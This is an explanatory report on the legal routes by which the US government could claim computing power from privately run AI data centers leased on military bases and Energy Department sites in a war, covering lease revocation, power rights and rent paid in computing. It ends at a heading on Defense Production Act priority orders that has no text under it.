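# Wartime government claims on privately run compute hosted on federal land

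## Private data centers on federal land and who owns what

Since 2025 the United States government has offered private companies land on military bases and nuclear sites to build AI data centers. These are buildings full of specialised chips that train and run AI models, together with the power and cooling the chips need. "Compute" means both the chips and the work they can do. Under these programs the companies raise the money, own what they build and sell the compute mostly to commercial customers, while the government still owns the land.

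Hosting a private data center on federal land is a property deal in peacetime, but in a war or serious crisis the government might want the chips for its own work. It has several legal ways to get them. Some come from its position as landlord, and others from general laws on industry and property that would apply equally to a data center on private land. What each allows depends on who owns which part of the site and on what the leases say, and most of those leases do not exist yet.

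### The leasing programs

Executive Order 14318, which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, directed the Defense, Interior and Energy departments to find suitable federal sites, streamline environmental reviews and lease the land competitively, according to CoStar's article *Pentagon's real estate mission*. The order concerns large projects. The Department of the Air Force's *Request for Lease Proposal for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Center Development* (2025), which follows the order's definition, requires more than 100 megawatts (MW) of new electrical load and at least $500 million of capital spending. A hundred megawatts is roughly what 100,000 households need.

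Under 10 U.S.C. 2667, the military services can lease out land that they own and do not want to sell, provided they get at least fair market value. A long lease of this kind to a private developer is called an enhanced-use lease. The Energy Department works under different laws, the Atomic Energy Act and the act that created the department, according to *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (Doran, Morton and colleagues, 2026). So a right that the government has as landlord on an Army base may not exist in the same form at a nuclear site.

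On October 15, 2025, the Air Force offered to lease parcels at five bases, Arnold (Tennessee), Edwards (California), McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst (New Jersey), Davis-Monthan (Arizona) and Robins (Georgia). The parcels totaled about 3,100 acres, more than 2,100 of them at Edwards (Losey, 2025, *US Air Force to lease base land for private AI data centers*). Leases could run for 50 years, or longer if the government decided that this served its interest or national defense. Arnold dropped out after no company bid for its parcels by the May 29, 2026, deadline (Miller, *Notification of AI Data Center No Proposal*). A second Air Force offer covers 4,700 acres in Alaska, at Joint Base Elmendorf-Richardson, Eielson Air Force Base and Clear Space Force Station. The Air Force gauged market interest in February 2026 and moved ahead on April 10 (U.S. Space Force, 2026), with bids due on June 29.

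The Army has gone further and named companies. On March 26, 2026, it chose the investment firm Carlyle to negotiate for about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, Texas, and CyrusOne, a data center company owned by funds that KKR and BlackRock manage, to negotiate for about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground, Utah. Bloomberg Government's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026) gives the lease term as 50 years. The Army hoped operations would start at Fort Bliss in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, and at Dugway in fiscal 2029. But it also warned in *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026) that the deal was not final.

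That first date looks optimistic. Escobar (2026), who represents El Paso in Congress, wrote to the Army secretary on May 21 about a project that still needed a term sheet and an environmental review. The project under discussion had reached nearly 2.5 gigawatts, and the Army had not finished assessing how to protect the site from attack. Dugway was still a proposal at the end of August, when KSL's *Goshute Indian tribe voices opposition to U.S. Army data center proposal* reported that the Skull Valley Band of Goshute Indians opposed it because they feared losing their groundwater.

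In November 2026 the Army opened another round, on different terms, at nine bases including Fort Bragg, Fort Hood and Joint Base Lewis-McChord. Cook (2026), in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*, reports that the leases run for 25 years, with a possible extension, and that proposals are due by January 18, 2027. The Army prefers a power plant and a data center together, will consider a power plant alone, and will reject a data center alone. If the public grid fails, the site must have power again within an hour and keep it for at least 14 days. A data center that meets this rule could keep running through a long blackout, when the government might most want it.

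The Energy Department identified 16 possible sites in April 2025 and narrowed them in July to four: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the former uranium enrichment plant at Paducah, Kentucky, and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Their fortunes have differed a good deal:

- **Idaho.** The department offered up to 100,000 acres in September 2025, far more than anywhere else, according to Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*. It expected to announce a selection that December.
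- **Oak Ridge.** The parcels here were small, 95 and 150 acres. The department received proposals and is turning them down for now, as Hellbender Press' *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* (2026) reported in late August. It wants to concentrate on leases at Paducah and at Portsmouth, Ohio, another former enrichment plant.
- **Paducah.** On July 29, 2026 the department announced a 1.8 GW campus with the developer Brookfield and the energy company NextEra, and more than $100 billion of private money. Niemeyer (2026), in *Hyperscale data center, natural gas-fired project planned for Paducah's former nuclear plant*, adds that NextEra will install two gigawatts of gas-fired generation at or near the site.
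- **Savannah River.** NNSA (2026), the department's nuclear weapons agency, chose the contractor Amentum on July 20 to negotiate a phased lease for a 1 GW data center with about 2 GW of its own generation, first from gas and later from nuclear power. The agency added that this was not a final lease award.

The agencies have mostly announced selections and negotiations, and the announcements described here include no signed data center lease. At most of these sites, the government can therefore still propose the clauses it would want in a war or other crisis, though a developer can refuse them or charge for them.

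### Who holds each layer

Several parties hold different parts of a large data center, and a claim on one part does not automatically carry the others with it.

The government keeps title to the land, and the developer, the company that leases the land and builds on it, owns the buildings. The government may also keep regulatory authority over the leased land and a right to inspect it, and it can require the developer to restore the ground when the lease ends. The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* states that private entities will own, finance, construct, operate and maintain the data centers. The Army's arrangement is much the same, and so was the Energy Department's at Oak Ridge, where the list of the lessee's tasks quoted by FedScoop includes designing, financing, owning and decommissioning.

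Power usually comes from the developer or from an energy company working with it. The Air Force requires its lessees to obtain all power and water at their own expense, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Bases to Host AI Data Centers on Unused Land*. Where the developer builds a dedicated plant, the Air Force wants the first right of refusal on its electricity during a grid outage. The basic terms of the offer therefore already include a government claim in a crisis, but only on electricity. A base that fully exercised this right could leave the data center without power, but it would not gain any computing capacity.

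Chip ownership varies more, and contracts between data center companies and their customers are rarely public. *Giga Energy signs USD $1 billion Texas data centre lease* (Bacudo, 2026) describes one ordinary private deal. The developer, Giga Energy, will own and operate a 60 MW site in Hunt County, Texas, for a single tenant, an AI cloud company whose work will run on the chips. The tenant will pay $1 billion in rent over ten years. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts (kW), including its share of cooling, 60 MW can power about 30,000 chips, and the rent comes to about $3,300 per chip per year. Current AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and age within a few years, so the rent almost certainly pays for a building with power and cooling, and the tenant brings its own chips. In other arrangements, the developer or a separate finance company buys the chips and rents them out.

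Telecom carriers normally own the fiber lines that lead to the site, and whoever owns the chips tends to own the switches and cables that connect the chips. The models and data belong to the tenant or, if the tenant is a cloud company, to its customers.

A small number of private employees staff these data centers. The Texas site is expected to have 24 permanent jobs and Paducah 600, or about one job for every two or three megawatts. On Air Force land, the employees might not pass through the base gate, because the Air Force intends to move the fence where the terrain allows, giving the data center its own entrance. An officer who wanted to take over such a site would depend on these employees to keep it running.

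Banks that finance a data center on federal land usually take security over the lease, the buildings and the rent that the tenant has promised to pay. They cannot take a mortgage on the land because the developer does not own it. They therefore worry about anything that could cut the lease short, and have a reason to resist broad emergency clauses before they lend.

This structure does not give the government use of the compute. The Air Force says the data centers on its bases are "not meant to primarily support mission data requirements" and will mainly serve commercial customers. It neither requires nor guarantees any use of its own, and a unit that wanted computing from a center on its base would have to negotiate a separate agreement outside the lease.

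By contrast, the Army's fact sheet on Dugway, quoted by KSL, ties the project to the Army's need for computing power for AI, drone swarms and command and control, and the Army would like to take some of its rent in computing. An Army official told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the Fort Bliss center was a strategic priority for the whole Department of War, the newer name for the Department of Defense. These statements don't give the Army a legal right to the chips, because a press statement does not bind a developer, still less the developer's tenant. Until the Army signs a lease that includes such a right, its position at Fort Bliss is not much stronger than the Air Force's at Edwards.

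### The example campus

The real projects are unfinished and their terms are mostly secret, so an invented campus serves as the example for each kind of claim. It is a 300 MW data center on 1,000 acres of an Army base, under an enhanced-use lease. Its 150,000 AI chips each draw about 2 kW, including cooling. One developer built the campus with bank loans and operates it, and one AI company is the tenant.

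This capacity is three times the Air Force's minimum, but it is less than Dugway's, which the Goshute tribe puts at 500 MW, and about a sixth of Paducah's. At the density of the Texas site, which fits 60 MW on roughly 30 acres, the data center would need only about 150 acres, leaving room for a power plant and a wide margin. At the Texas rent, the tenant would pay the developer about $500 million a year.

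| Layer | Who holds it on the example campus |
| --- | --- |
| Land | The Army |
| Buildings and cooling | The developer |
| Power supply | The developer, which has its own gas plant on the site |
| Chips and the network between them | The tenant |
| Fiber lines to the outside | Telecom carriers |
| Operating staff | Roughly 100 employees of the developer; the tenant's engineers mostly work from elsewhere |
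| Models and data | The tenant and its customers |
| Security for the loans | The banks, over the lease, the buildings and the tenant's rent |

The Army's only contract here is with the developer. The tenant, which owns the chips, has promised the Army nothing. In a war the government could try five kinds of claim on the campus:

- As landlord, the Army could use whatever powers the lease gives it, up to revocation, which means ending the lease before its term is up.
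- If the Army had agreed to take rent in computing, it could call on the share of the chips' time that the developer owed it.
- Under the Defense Production Act, a law of 1950 on industrial supply, the government could place a priority order, which a company must accept and serve before unrelated work, with limited exceptions.
- The government could seize the campus, or the use of it for a time, and pay the owners the just compensation that the Fifth Amendment to the Constitution requires.
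- If the companies had signed a standby contract in peacetime, the government could activate it and receive the capacity they had promised, much as it can call up airliners through the Civil Reserve Air Fleet.

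## What the landlord can do under the lease

The Army owns the land under the example campus, so in a war it could first try to end the lease and take the property back, as any landlord might. Whether it may do so depends mostly on what the Secretary of the Army agreed to at signing, possibly decades earlier. Revocation would give the Army land and perhaps an empty building, but not 150,000 working chips.

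### Land the Army can spare for now

Section 2667, the U.S. Code's provision for leasing military property, applies only to land that a military service controls and still wants to own, but that is "not for the time needed for public use". An unused strip that separates a base from its civilian neighbors is a typical example. Congress removed the public-use test in 2000 and restored it in 2008.

It is unclear how far ahead the test requires the Army to look. *Defense Infrastructure* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal programs for Congress, interprets the test as covering the whole lease term. Nobody can honestly make that forecast for 50 years. The Air Force took a narrower view at Hill Air Force Base in Utah. It had promised a developer a site free of tenants, but a military repair center for generators and rail equipment was still operating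 there. Moving the center would have cost $37 million to $45 million, and Air Force officials thought the developer could sue for $41 million if it stayed. The Air Force's legal position was that each new lease on the site had to meet the 2008 test unless doing so would breach its earlier agreement, which meant that a promise to a developer could take priority over the military's own current use of the land.

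On either reading, the test applies when the Army signs the lease. Nothing in section 2667 ends a lease because the Army later finds it needs the land.

The services have sensibly offered land that they are unlikely to want back. The parcels at Edwards lie around the inside perimeter, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers*. At Fort Bliss, Army representatives told Escobar that sites deeper inside the base could interfere with training and testing. Offering such land makes a conflict less likely but also reduces the value of a right to recover it.

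A lease can run longer than five years only if the Secretary finds that the longer term will promote the national defense or be in the public interest. In 2022 Congress also called for guidance on when a term of more than 25 years is appropriate. The leases in the Army's November 2026 offer run for exactly 25 years, and those under negotiation for Fort Bliss and Dugway would run for 50.

### How revocation became optional

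By default, a lease under section 2667 "shall permit the Secretary to revoke the lease at any time". The Secretary can leave that clause out after finding that omitting it will promote the national defense or be in the public interest.

Until 1976, a second rule required every such lease to be revocable during a national emergency declared by the President, even if the Secretary had given up the general right to revoke. Congress repealed this rule in the National Emergencies Act (Public Law 94-412), as part of a wider effort to limit standing emergency powers. The rule was broader than it looks because the emergency that President Truman declared in December 1950, during the Korean War, was still in force in 1976, so the services could have used an emergency clause at any time in between.

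Today a declaration of war or emergency changes a section 2667 lease only if the lease provides for it. The Secretary can still include such a clause, because the section allows any terms he considers will promote the national defense. But he has to get the developer to agree to it at signing, when the developer's banks are reviewing the draft and war may seem unlikely.

The record suggests that the government often can't revoke a lease at will. GAO studied nine of the 17 enhanced-use leases in force at the end of fiscal year 2010, three from each military service. None of the seven that ran for more than five years had a clause letting the government revoke at any time, while the two shorter ones did. GAO did not choose the nine at random, so the share may differ across the whole program. Officials explained that commercial lenders would not finance a project that the government might end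 before they were repaid, and that reasoning applies to any large project.

The required finding did little to prevent the omission of the revocation clause. Six of the seven leases stated only that omitting it served the national defense or the public interest, and the seventh, at Fort Sam Houston in Texas, included no such statement. The service could not produce an analysis supporting the decision in any of the seven cases. The statute does not require one, so a Secretary can give up the right to revoke a lease for 50 years with a one-sentence finding.

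Fort Sam Houston also shows what happens when a base needs property it has leased out. In 2001 the Army leased three large, run-down buildings to a developer, who was to renovate them as offices for private tenants. After the attacks of September 11 the Army restricted access to the base, which made private tenants harder to find. It later moved several of its own organizations there and needed offices for them. The leases had no clause allowing the Army to end them, so it rented nearly all the renovated space from the developer. Officials considered recovering the one building that the developer had not started renovating, but they expected early termination to be very expensive and converted an old barracks instead. When the Army wanted some of the leased land for a lodging facility, it had to offer other land in exchange, and the developer gained about five acres overall.

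This was only office space, and the sums were small compared with those in a 300 MW data center. Still, the Army had an urgent need on its own base and ended up negotiating as a customer.

A lease can limit the government's right to end it to certain circumstances. The Navy had no general right to revoke its lease at San Diego, but could end it if the property was required for federal use. Banks accept this more easily than a general right to revoke, because the government cannot end the lease at will. The services can also terminate a lease if the developer defaults, but not if it meets its obligations. At Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico, the lessee of 8.3 acres had built nothing and paid no ground rent since 2005, and the Air Force terminated the lease for default in December 2010.

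### What the new leases settle

The older leases covered facilities such as offices, a wastewater plant and an airport. An Army spokesperson told DefenseScoop in February 2026 that the current round, if it succeeded, would produce the first enhanced-use leases for data centers on Army bases (*Army looks to lease out land on 4 military installations*).

The Army's January 2026 notice, reproduced in SAM Daily's *Enhanced use lease for commercial data centers* (2026), came with a sample lease and a sample business terms agreement. Companies accepted both by bidding, and the Army warned that the substantive lease clauses were "not subject to further negotiation". On paper, a bidder could not remove an emergency clause if the sample contained one. The terms may have been more negotiable in practice, since the Army kept the right to change them and to reopen discussions over the rent, and an Army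 spokesman told CoStar in May that negotiations with the chosen developers were still going on.

The June 2026 offer of land for power plants also had a sample lease and business terms agreement among its attachments, as listed in G2Xchange's *RFP for Enhanced Use Lease (“EUL”) Opportunity Commercial Power Generation* (2026). But the notices for both rounds only name these samples and do not reproduce their clauses on revocation, emergency use or lenders. For those points the statute is the only firm guide, and it settles rather little:

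| Matter | What the statute or the Army's notice settles | What the lease would have to settle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revocation | The Secretary can revoke at any time, unless he has found that omitting the clause serves defense or the public interest | Whether the clause is there, and how much notice the Army must give |
| Use in an emergency | Nothing since 1976 | Any right to use the buildings or the chips |
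| Buildings | The developer owns them and must restore the land before the lease expires | Whether the Army can keep them after an early revocation |
| Chips | Nothing | Any limit on removing them, which the tenant would also have to accept |
| Lenders | Nothing | Warning before revocation, time to fix a default, a right to bring in a new developer |
| Payment after revocation | Nothing | Any sum that the Army owes the developer |

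The duty to restore the land means the Army planned to get back bare ground. If it had expected to need the facility itself, it would more naturally have asked for an option to keep it.

The Army's inspection rights would not help it much either. They allow an inspector to check that the developer is complying with the lease, but they do not entitle the Army to run anything on the chips and may not extend to the tenant's computer systems. Audit rights and data-handling rules typically come with a federal procurement contract, which the government would sign as a customer.

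The base commander may have more practical power through control of the gate. Where an Air Force data center has no entrance of its own, its staff must meet the base's security requirements. On the example campus, a commander who closed the gate in a crisis could keep out the roughly 100 employees who run the site. The Army could stop the data center this way, or at least let it run down, but could not make it work for the Army.

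### First call on the electricity

The clearest right the recent offers give the Air Force in a crisis is a right of first refusal on a developer's on-site power during a grid outage. Such a right normally means that the seller must offer something to the holder before selling it to anyone else. The Air Force would still have to pay for the power. At Edwards, it said it would negotiate any purchase separately, and the Department of the Air Force told bidders that it had no obligation to buy any.

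The Army asks for more in its June power-plant offer, under which the developer sells its electricity to other customers in normal times but must support the base in any grid outage longer than four hours. The Army issued its latest offer on November 19, according to J News Network's *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (2026). *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes that offer's 14-day backup rule as a duty to keep the base running, so the data center might get only the electricity that the base did not take.

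On the example campus, the effect would be moderate. Suppose the gas plant produces only the 300 MW the data center uses, and the base needs 40 MW in a blackout. At 2 kW per chip, the developer would have to switch off about 20,000 of the 150,000 chips, or 13%. If the plant had 40 MW of spare capacity, the developer could keep them all on. The base could hardly take the other 260 MW, even if it had a right to them, because its own wiring and equipment could not use that much power.

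The Army can use these rights when the grid fails for any reason, such as an ice storm, but not in a war that leaves the grid intact. If an enemy cut the grid, the Army's claim on power could also conflict with any claim it had on compute, since each megawatt sent to the base would be one less for the chips.

### Energy Department sites

Section 2667 applies only to the military departments and the defense agencies, so its rules do not cover Idaho, Paducah or Savannah River. Doran and colleagues explain that the Energy Department's own laws let it sell, lease or otherwise dispose of property that the government first acquired for atomic energy purposes. Before leasing, the department must consider whether it needs the land for its own missions, along with land use plans, environmental effects and the interests of nearby communities and tribes.

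That resembles the Army's public-use test, but the Army's default right to revoke at any time does not apply here. A right to end the Paducah lease early would have to come from the lease itself or from the department's own statutes. The government could well have a weaker hold on a private data center at a nuclear site than on one at an Army base, despite the nuclear site's guards and history of weapons work.

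### Ending the lease on the example campus

Suppose the Army negotiated better terms than it usually has, and its lease for the example campus lets it revoke at any time. A war begins, the Army wants computing power, and the Secretary revokes the lease.

The developer loses its right to occupy the 1,000 acres, and the tenant loses its place too because it rents from the developer. But the tenant still owns the chips. If 72 chips share a rack, as in one common design, it has about 2,100 racks to disconnect and truck away. It can move its models and data out much sooner over the fiber lines, and most of its engineers already work elsewhere. The developer's employees know how to run the cooling and the gas plant, but they have no contract with the Army.

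The Army could persuade some of them to stay, and it might keep the buildings if the lease allowed that. It would then have a power plant and a large, cooled hall without computers. To fill the hall, the Army would have to buy 150,000 chips in wartime or buy the ones on the trucks. If soldiers stopped the trucks, the Army would be seizing private property, which requires separate legal authority and payment.

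The country could also lose computing capacity. The tenant could not run its chips again until it found another site with 300 MW of power and cooling, and sites of that size are scarce. In the meantime, its customers could not use the chips, and some of them might be doing government work.

Finding another company to run the campus would take time too. At Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland, the first developer of an enhanced-use lease went bankrupt and another took over the project. The Army's project manager there said the early schedule slipped by six to 12 months. That project was still being built, so the comparison is loose. But more can go wrong when a data center changes hands, and the Army would be managing the change during a war.

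Revocation would make sense if the Army wanted the land, say for a training range or an air defense battery, or if it wanted the data center gone. But the power is probably most useful as a threat. The developer would lose about $500 million a year in rent and its banks would lose their security, so both would press the tenant to give the Army some computing time in exchange for keeping the lease. However, the tenant may prefer to leave, especially if it has room for its work elsewhere. The banks can also foresee this threat, which gives them one more reason to insist that the clause never goes into the lease.

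### The airport precedent

The federal government has handled this problem differently with airports. Under 49 U.S.C. 47151 to 47153, agencies can convey surplus federal property to states, local governments and other public bodies for use as public airports. During a national emergency declared by the President or Congress, the government may use, control or possess any part of such an airport without charge, but it must pay for the upkeep of whatever it uses exclusively, a fair share of the upkeep of whatever it shares, and a fair rent for improvements the airport made without federal help. The Secretary of Transportation can waive these terms in some circumstances.

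The right covers the whole working airport, even if the government originally conveyed only part of the land. The airport keeps its owner, its runways and most likely its staff, and military aircraft start landing there. The lease rule that Congress repealed in 1976 similarly applied in a national emergency, but it only let the government end the lease.

Nothing in section 2667 prevents the Army from asking for airport-style terms in a data center lease, but it would have less bargaining power than the government has when it transfers land for an airport. A city usually pays little or nothing for airport land and can accept some conditions in return, while a data center developer must pay at least fair market value. The improvements are also almost entirely private. If the Army took over the whole example campus on airport terms, a fair rent at the Texas rate would be around $42 million a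 month for the building, power and cooling, excluding the chips.

The trigger would also need rewriting. Presidents commonly keep dozens of national emergencies in force at once, mostly as a legal basis for sanctions, so a clause copied from the airport law would already be triggered when the developer signed. Banks would probably insist on a narrower trigger, such as a declared war, and on limits to how much of the site the Army could use and for how long.

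The chips on the example campus belong to the developer's tenant, an AI company that has no agreement with the Army. The developer cannot promise the use of property it does not own, and the tenant could remove the chips, whereas an airport owns its runway and cannot move it. For the clause to work, the Army would have to require the developer to put matching terms in its contract with the tenant, including a duty to leave the chips in place and keep them running during the emergency. An AI company that could rent similar space on private land without those terms would want a discount for accepting them.

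## Rent paid in computing

A developer on an Army base owes rent for the land and could pay some of it in computing. On the example campus, this would give the Army a contractual right to working chips before any war began, which revoking the lease would not. The amount of computing the Army could claim depends mostly on the land's value.

### What the Army can accept as rent

Section 2667 of the U.S. Code requires the developer to pay at least the fair market value of the lease, in cash or in kind. The service secretary determines that value, and the Army's January 2026 offer, reproduced in SAM Daily, left the appraisal to the Army. A company that badly wants a site can offer more than fair market value.

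Payment in kind often means building work. Mining companies leasing land at four Army bases will pay by funding and carrying out infrastructure improvements, according to Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Army Announces Base Lease Agreements with Critical Minerals*. The statute's list of acceptable payments includes upkeep of military property, new buildings, utilities and industrial equipment. It does not mention computing, but a few items might cover it.

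The closest item on the list is "such other services relating to activities that will occur on the leased property", where the secretary considers them appropriate. This seems to include computing time, because computing is the main activity in a data center. Congress also wrote that the services "may include" its example, industrial process optimization, and left the choice to the secretary. A narrower reading would cover services that help run a base or a plant, but not whatever the lessee sells. It has some support, because Congress gave only that one example and most of the list concerns buildings, utilities and factory equipment.

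Another item allows the "provision of facilities" for the secretary's use. That would cover a data hall with power and cooling, set aside for the Army. Whether it covers the chips inside is less clear, so the Army might have to buy those from its own budget.

The statute also lets a developer pay rent with new industrial plant equipment on the leased land, including its installation and maintenance, but only if the government becomes the owner. Counting AI chips as industrial plant equipment would be a strained reading. If the Army's lawyers accepted it, the Army would own its chips and need no one's permission to use them in a war, though it would still need the developer's power and cooling.

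Cash rent is much less useful for obtaining computing. It goes into a special Treasury account, and the service can spend it only in the amounts that Congress appropriates. The permitted uses include repairs, construction, leasing facilities and paying for utilities, but not computing, and at least half of the money is reserved for the base that earned it. A base could therefore use a data center's cash rent to repair its roofs but could not readily buy time on the center's chips. Rent paid directly in computing never enters the account, so the Army can use it without waiting for Congress to appropriate money.

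### The $500,000 limit

A lease under section 2667 cannot commit the service or the Defense Department to pay more than $500,000 a year. This limit also applies to leasebacks, in which the government rents back part of what it has leased out.

The $500,000 limit applies to money the government pays, so it does not cap the computing a developer can owe as rent. But it rules out the simplest way to get more computing, a lease clause committing the Army to buy, say, a tenth of the chips' time for the life of the lease. If an hour on one chip costs $2, $500,000 buys 250,000 chip-hours, enough to run about 29 of the campus's 150,000 chips for a year. To buy more, the Army needs a separate contract and an appropriation to pay for it.

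The likely purpose is to stop a military service from promising a developer decades of payments that Congress never approved. The Army's January offer likewise required each project to be viable without any Army commitment or contribution. David Fitzgerald, the official performing the duties of deputy undersecretary of the Army, said the Army does not want to be "the sole source of return on investment", according to Breaking Defense's *Companies to enter negotiations to build commercial data centers on Army installations* (2026). A developer therefore has to fill its building with commercial customers, who will already be using nearly all the chips when a crisis comes.

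An option to buy computing might get around the limit. The lease could oblige the developer to sell the Army extra computing at a fixed price whenever it asks, without obliging the Army to buy any. The Army would then arguably have committed itself to no payments, though it would still need appropriated money when it used the option.

### What the Army and the Air Force have asked for

The January offer allowed rent in cash, in kind or both, and stated the Army's objective as maximizing its financial return. After choosing Carlyle and CyrusOne in March, the Army placed more emphasis on computing. A spokesperson said it would receive "a key portion of the dedicated data computation capabilities" instead of cash, according to Truthout's *Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data Centers*.

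The Washington Times (2026) similarly describes the Army's share as a portion of each center's computing power dedicated to AI-driven weapons systems and decision-making platforms. Bisnow's *Army Taps KKR And Carlyle For $4B Of Data Centers* reports that the Army is entitled to a percentage of each facility's capacity. None of the accounts gives the percentage.

Army officials have also said that the developers may sell "excess" capacity, which could suggest that the Army takes what it needs first. But the Texas Tribune reports that at Fort Bliss, Carlyle would use most of the capacity for its own business, and the military would have access to a more secure portion.

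Even if the percentage were known, the amount of computing would be uncertain because the project's size is uncertain. Fitzgerald told reporters in April that the Army was aiming for about 100 MW of computing at Fort Bliss at first, and that the complex would need 3 GW by 2029. At 2 kW per chip, 1% would be 500 chips at 100 MW and 15,000 at 3 GW. The negotiations have also taken longer than planned. Fitzgerald had hoped to sign a first agreement under the Army's wider private-investment plan by July 1, but EconoTimes' *Army Opens Nine Sites to Power and Data Center Proposals* (2026), published on November 29, mentions no finalized lease for either data center.

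CoStar reports that the Air Force, unlike the Army, is seeking cash rent at fair market value. Its earlier offer at five bases was more flexible, and the questions and answers published by Edwards Air Force Base allow cash, payment in kind or both. Both services lease under the same statute, so the Air Force could also ask for computing as rent. So far it has said only that it may buy services from the data centers (Mesch, 2025, *Air Force planning to lease land at bases*). In a war, an Air Force unit would then be an ordinary customer of the neighboring data center, and might find a better offer in another state.

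Cash has a clear value, whereas analysts told CoStar that payment in kind makes a project's income harder to predict and value. Tyson Slocum of the advocacy group Public Citizen fears a "sweetheart deal", in which developers get land for well below the market rate. The Army spokesperson told Truthout that taxpayers gain through "massive cost avoidance", because the Army receives computing without paying for a data center.

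That saving is real only if the Army would otherwise have bought the same computing and the lease values it at a fair price. Section 2667 sets a minimum rent but no method for pricing an hour on a chip. If the lease credits the developer with $4 for an hour that other customers buy for $2, the rent may look adequate even though the Army gets half the computing it should.

### How much computing the land would buy

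The example campus shows how large the share might be. The calculation assumes that the land rents for $20,000 per acre per year and that an hour on one chip costs $2.

The 1,000 acres then bring in $20 million a year, which buys 10 million chip-hours. With that, the Army could keep about 1,140 chips running all year, under 1% of the 150,000 on the campus. With ten times the rent, its share would still be less than 8%.

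| | $20,000 per acre | $200,000 per acre |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rent per year | $20 million | $200 million |
| Chip-hours at $2 each | 10 million | 100 million |
| Chips running all year | About 1,140 | About 11,400 |
| Share of the campus's chips | 0.8% | 7.6% |
| Alternatively, powered space without chips | 12 MW (4%) | 120 MW (40%) |

The last row uses the price of the Texas lease that Bacudo describes, which works out to about $1.7 million per megawatt per year for a building with power and cooling. If the Army took its $20 million as space at that rate, it would get 12 MW, enough for 6,000 chips. It would have to buy the chips itself, which would cost well over $100 million at tens of thousands of dollars each.

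The Texas price also suggests that the right-hand column is too generous. A ground rent of $200 million would take 40% of the $500 million a year that the tenant pays, before the developer paid its lenders or staff. The $20 million rent would take 4%, which is more plausible.

The share is small because the Army is renting out land, and land is a minor cost of a data center. The building might need only 150 of the 1,000 acres. If the developer leased just those, the rent would fall to $3 million and the Army's share to about 170 chips, although the data center would be the same size. The share would be even smaller at Fort Bliss, where 1,384 acres at $20,000 per acre would pay for about 1,600 chips, out of the roughly 1.5 million that a 3-gigawatt site could hold.

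The Army can obtain a "key portion" of such a site only if the land is worth far more than $20,000 an acre or the developer pays more than the minimum. An appraiser might value the parcel as a data center site, with power and permits on the way, rather than as desert, and a developer might pay extra to build sooner. To get 5% of the chips on the example campus, the Army would need rent worth about $131 million a year, or $131,000 per acre.

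The unit used to set the Army's share also matters, because the lease may last 50 years and the chips only a few. If the Army is promised a fixed number of today's chips, it could end up with obsolete machines. A fixed dollar amount buys more computing as prices fall, but inflation erodes it. A percentage of capacity grows with the site and would probably serve the Army best in a long war. It is also the hardest for a bank to value, because it includes a share of everything the developer builds later.

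The same rent could meet other needs. A base commander may prefer to have leaking barracks repaired, and section 2667 requires that utility services a developer provides as rent give priority to keeping power on when the grid fails. If the developer's backup power for the base counts toward the rent, less is left to pay in computing.

### Turning a share into a wartime claim

The Army's share of 1,140 chips is a peacetime allowance. The lease needs further terms to let the Army use more chips in a war, or even to guarantee that it can use those 1,140 when it needs them.

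A surge clause would let the Army's share rise in an emergency, for example from 1,140 chips to 15,000, a tenth of the campus, for 90 days. The extra computing would cost about $60 million at $2 per chip-hour, which is 120 times what the lease can commit the Army to pay in a year. The Army could instead save up its rent. If it went without its computing for three years, the developer would owe it 30 million chip-hours, enough to run 15,000 chips for 83 days. But the developer cannot store computing, so it would have to displace the tenant's work during the crisis to provide those hours, and the tenant would want compensation for agreeing to that in advance.

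Scheduling priority determines when the Army gets its computing time. On a large shared system, software assigns jobs to chips and sets when they run. If the lease guarantees only a yearly total, such as 10 million chip-hours, the developer could supply them at night or in a slow month and still meet its obligation. With priority, the Army's jobs start at once and other customers' jobs wait. The yearly total stays the same, but the Army could use much of it in the week it needed it most.

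Separate rooms address security. In its November 2026 offer, the Army's first preference is for hardened, physically isolated campuses built for Top Secret work, according to J News Network. These would have to meet ICD 705, the intelligence agencies' standard for rooms used to handle highly classified material. Large commercial AI centers are its second preference. If the Army controls its own room, with its own chips and locks, it does not have to ask the operator to displace other customers.

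Separate rooms, however, make it harder for the Army to add computing in a surge. The chips in the Army's room are ready for secret work, but their number is fixed. The other 149,000 or so are on the tenant's network, and the Army could not simply move a classified job onto them. The developer could build the secure room larger than the Army needs in peacetime and leave part of it empty, but at the Texas price, 12 MW of empty space would use up the whole $20 million rent.

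To honor any of these terms, the developer would have to buy chips for the Army, buy time on the tenant's chips and pass it on, or write the Army's rights into the tenant's contract. A surge depends on the tenant, because no one else on the campus has 15,000 chips. If the developer failed to deliver in a war, the Army could claim damages or terminate the lease for default, but neither would give it any computing.

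### Whether a small share is worth having

The Army has a good reason to take even 1,140 chips. To use them, it would have to get security clearances for some of the operator's staff, run protected lines from the base to the data hall, and adapt its software to the chips. It would do this in peacetime, when mistakes do less harm. If it later needed 10,000 chips, it would be expanding an arrangement that already worked. Some military jobs are also small. Major General Curtis Taylor, the commander at Fort Bliss, suggested to The Texas Tribune that such a center could securely hold the database of every soldier's pay and entitlements, which would not need a tenth of a 300 MW campus.

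A critic would reply that these preparations cover only the Army's room. The tenant's engineers would have no clearances, its network would have no protected lines, and the Army would have no right to the tenant's chips. The Army could gain the same experience by renting secure computing from a commercial cloud company, and could then take the tenant's rent in repairs or cash. The Army plans to use the centers for drone swarms, advanced simulations and real-time analysis, which could need far more than 1,140 chips in a war.

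The critic is right about the quantity. But experience at another company's site is a weaker substitute, because it would not teach the Army how this campus runs or give it staff there who are cleared to help. The size of that advantage depends on whether the same people run the Army's part of the building and the tenant's. If the operator's cleared technicians also look after the tenant's halls, the Army has people on site who know the other 149,000 chips. If the Army insists on the isolated campus it prefers, with a separate staff, it gets better security but learns much less about those chips.

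## Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

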